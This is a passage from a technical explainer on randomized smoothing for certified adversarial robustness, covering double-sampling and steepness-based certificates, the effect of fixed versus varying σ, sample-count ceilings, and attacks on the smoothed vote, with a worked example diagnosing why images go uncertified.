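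A certificate can cover a larger radius if it uses more information than the class probabilities. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, also measure how often the network is right under a second kind of noise, which rules out some of the worst-case networks. In their ImageNet test, more samples barely changed the standard certificate but kept improving theirs. For the same classifier with σ = 0.25, the standard method certified 13.4% of images at radius 0.75 and double sampling certified 17.3%. A replication, *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023), got 17.5%. About 4% of the images were therefore robust at that radius even though the standard method didn't certify them.

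Delattre and colleagues use the steepness of the base network instead, because a network whose outputs change slowly cannot have the abrupt boundary of the worst case. On CIFAR-10, this brought the certified curve closer to accuracy under attack. But the new curve does not guarantee robustness, because they had to estimate the steepness. For one ordinary network trained with noise, they estimated a steepness of 19, while the provable upper limit was about 10 billion. They also warn that their attack did not target the vote directly, so the measured accuracy under attack is probably too high.

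Most certificates still use class probabilities alone. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that this lets the same formula work for any classifier without modification.

### Keeping σ fixed along the curve

Changing σ changes the smoothed classifier, and researchers usually train a new base network for each σ as well. A curve that uses the best σ at each radius therefore has the same problem as one that uses a retrained network at each radius. Cohen and colleagues' main ImageNet results are of this kind:

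| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy | σ listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

Certified accuracy falls by 37 points from the first row to the last, while accuracy on unperturbed images falls by 23. Much of the decline therefore comes from switching to classifiers that make more mistakes on the original images.

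The third row also appears to contain an error. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius is 1.91, so certified accuracy at 2.0 must be zero. The 19% probably comes from the classifier with σ = 1.

Keeping σ fixed avoids comparing different classifiers, but certified accuracy is then zero beyond the ceiling, however robust the classifier is. With σ = 0.25, for example, it would be zero at radius 1.0. A fixed-σ plot should therefore mark the ceiling, because the curve beyond it doesn't measure robustness.

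### Raising n and attacking the vote

With σ fixed, any image that becomes certified when n rises was uncertified only because of sampling. An upper confidence bound on p, computed from the same votes, shows whether more samples could help. To certify radius 0.75 with σ = 0.25, p must be at least Φ(3) = 0.99865. If an image gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the upper bound is about 0.991, so more samples will almost certainly not certify it at that radius.

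An attack can look for real losses of robustness, but it has to change the vote, not just fool the base network. Confirming a counterexample also takes sampling, to show that another class wins there. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* reports a 20-step attack on the ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, averaging gradients over 1,000 noisy copies at each step. The attack changed the vote for 17% of certified images within 1.5 times the certified radius. It did so for 53% within twice the certified radius, so the critical radius for those images is less than double the certified one. The other 47% may be robust at twice the radius, or the attack may have missed their counterexamples.

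Suppose a researcher uses σ = 0.25 and 1,000 samples and certifies 600 images at radius 0.5 but none at 0.75, which is above the ceiling of 0.62. The follow-up tests on those 600 images at 0.75 might give:

| Result at radius 0.75 | Images | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Certified with 100,000 samples | 380 | Too few samples |
| Vote changed by an attack | 130 | Real loss of robustness |
| Neither, upper bound on p at least 0.99865 | 20 | Unclear, and more samples may help |
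| Neither, upper bound on p below 0.99865 | 70 | Certificate too loose, or attack too weak |

Without these tests, researchers can easily blame the wrong cause. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports certified accuracy up to 30 points below robustness under attack and attributes the gap to using only 200 samples. But the attack was limited in ℓ∞ distance and the certificate in ℓ2. The attack figure also covers only inputs that the classifier got right without a perturbation, while the certified figure covers all inputs. The small sample probably contributes, but a rerun with more samples and an ℓ2 attack on the vote, scored on the same inputs, would show how much.
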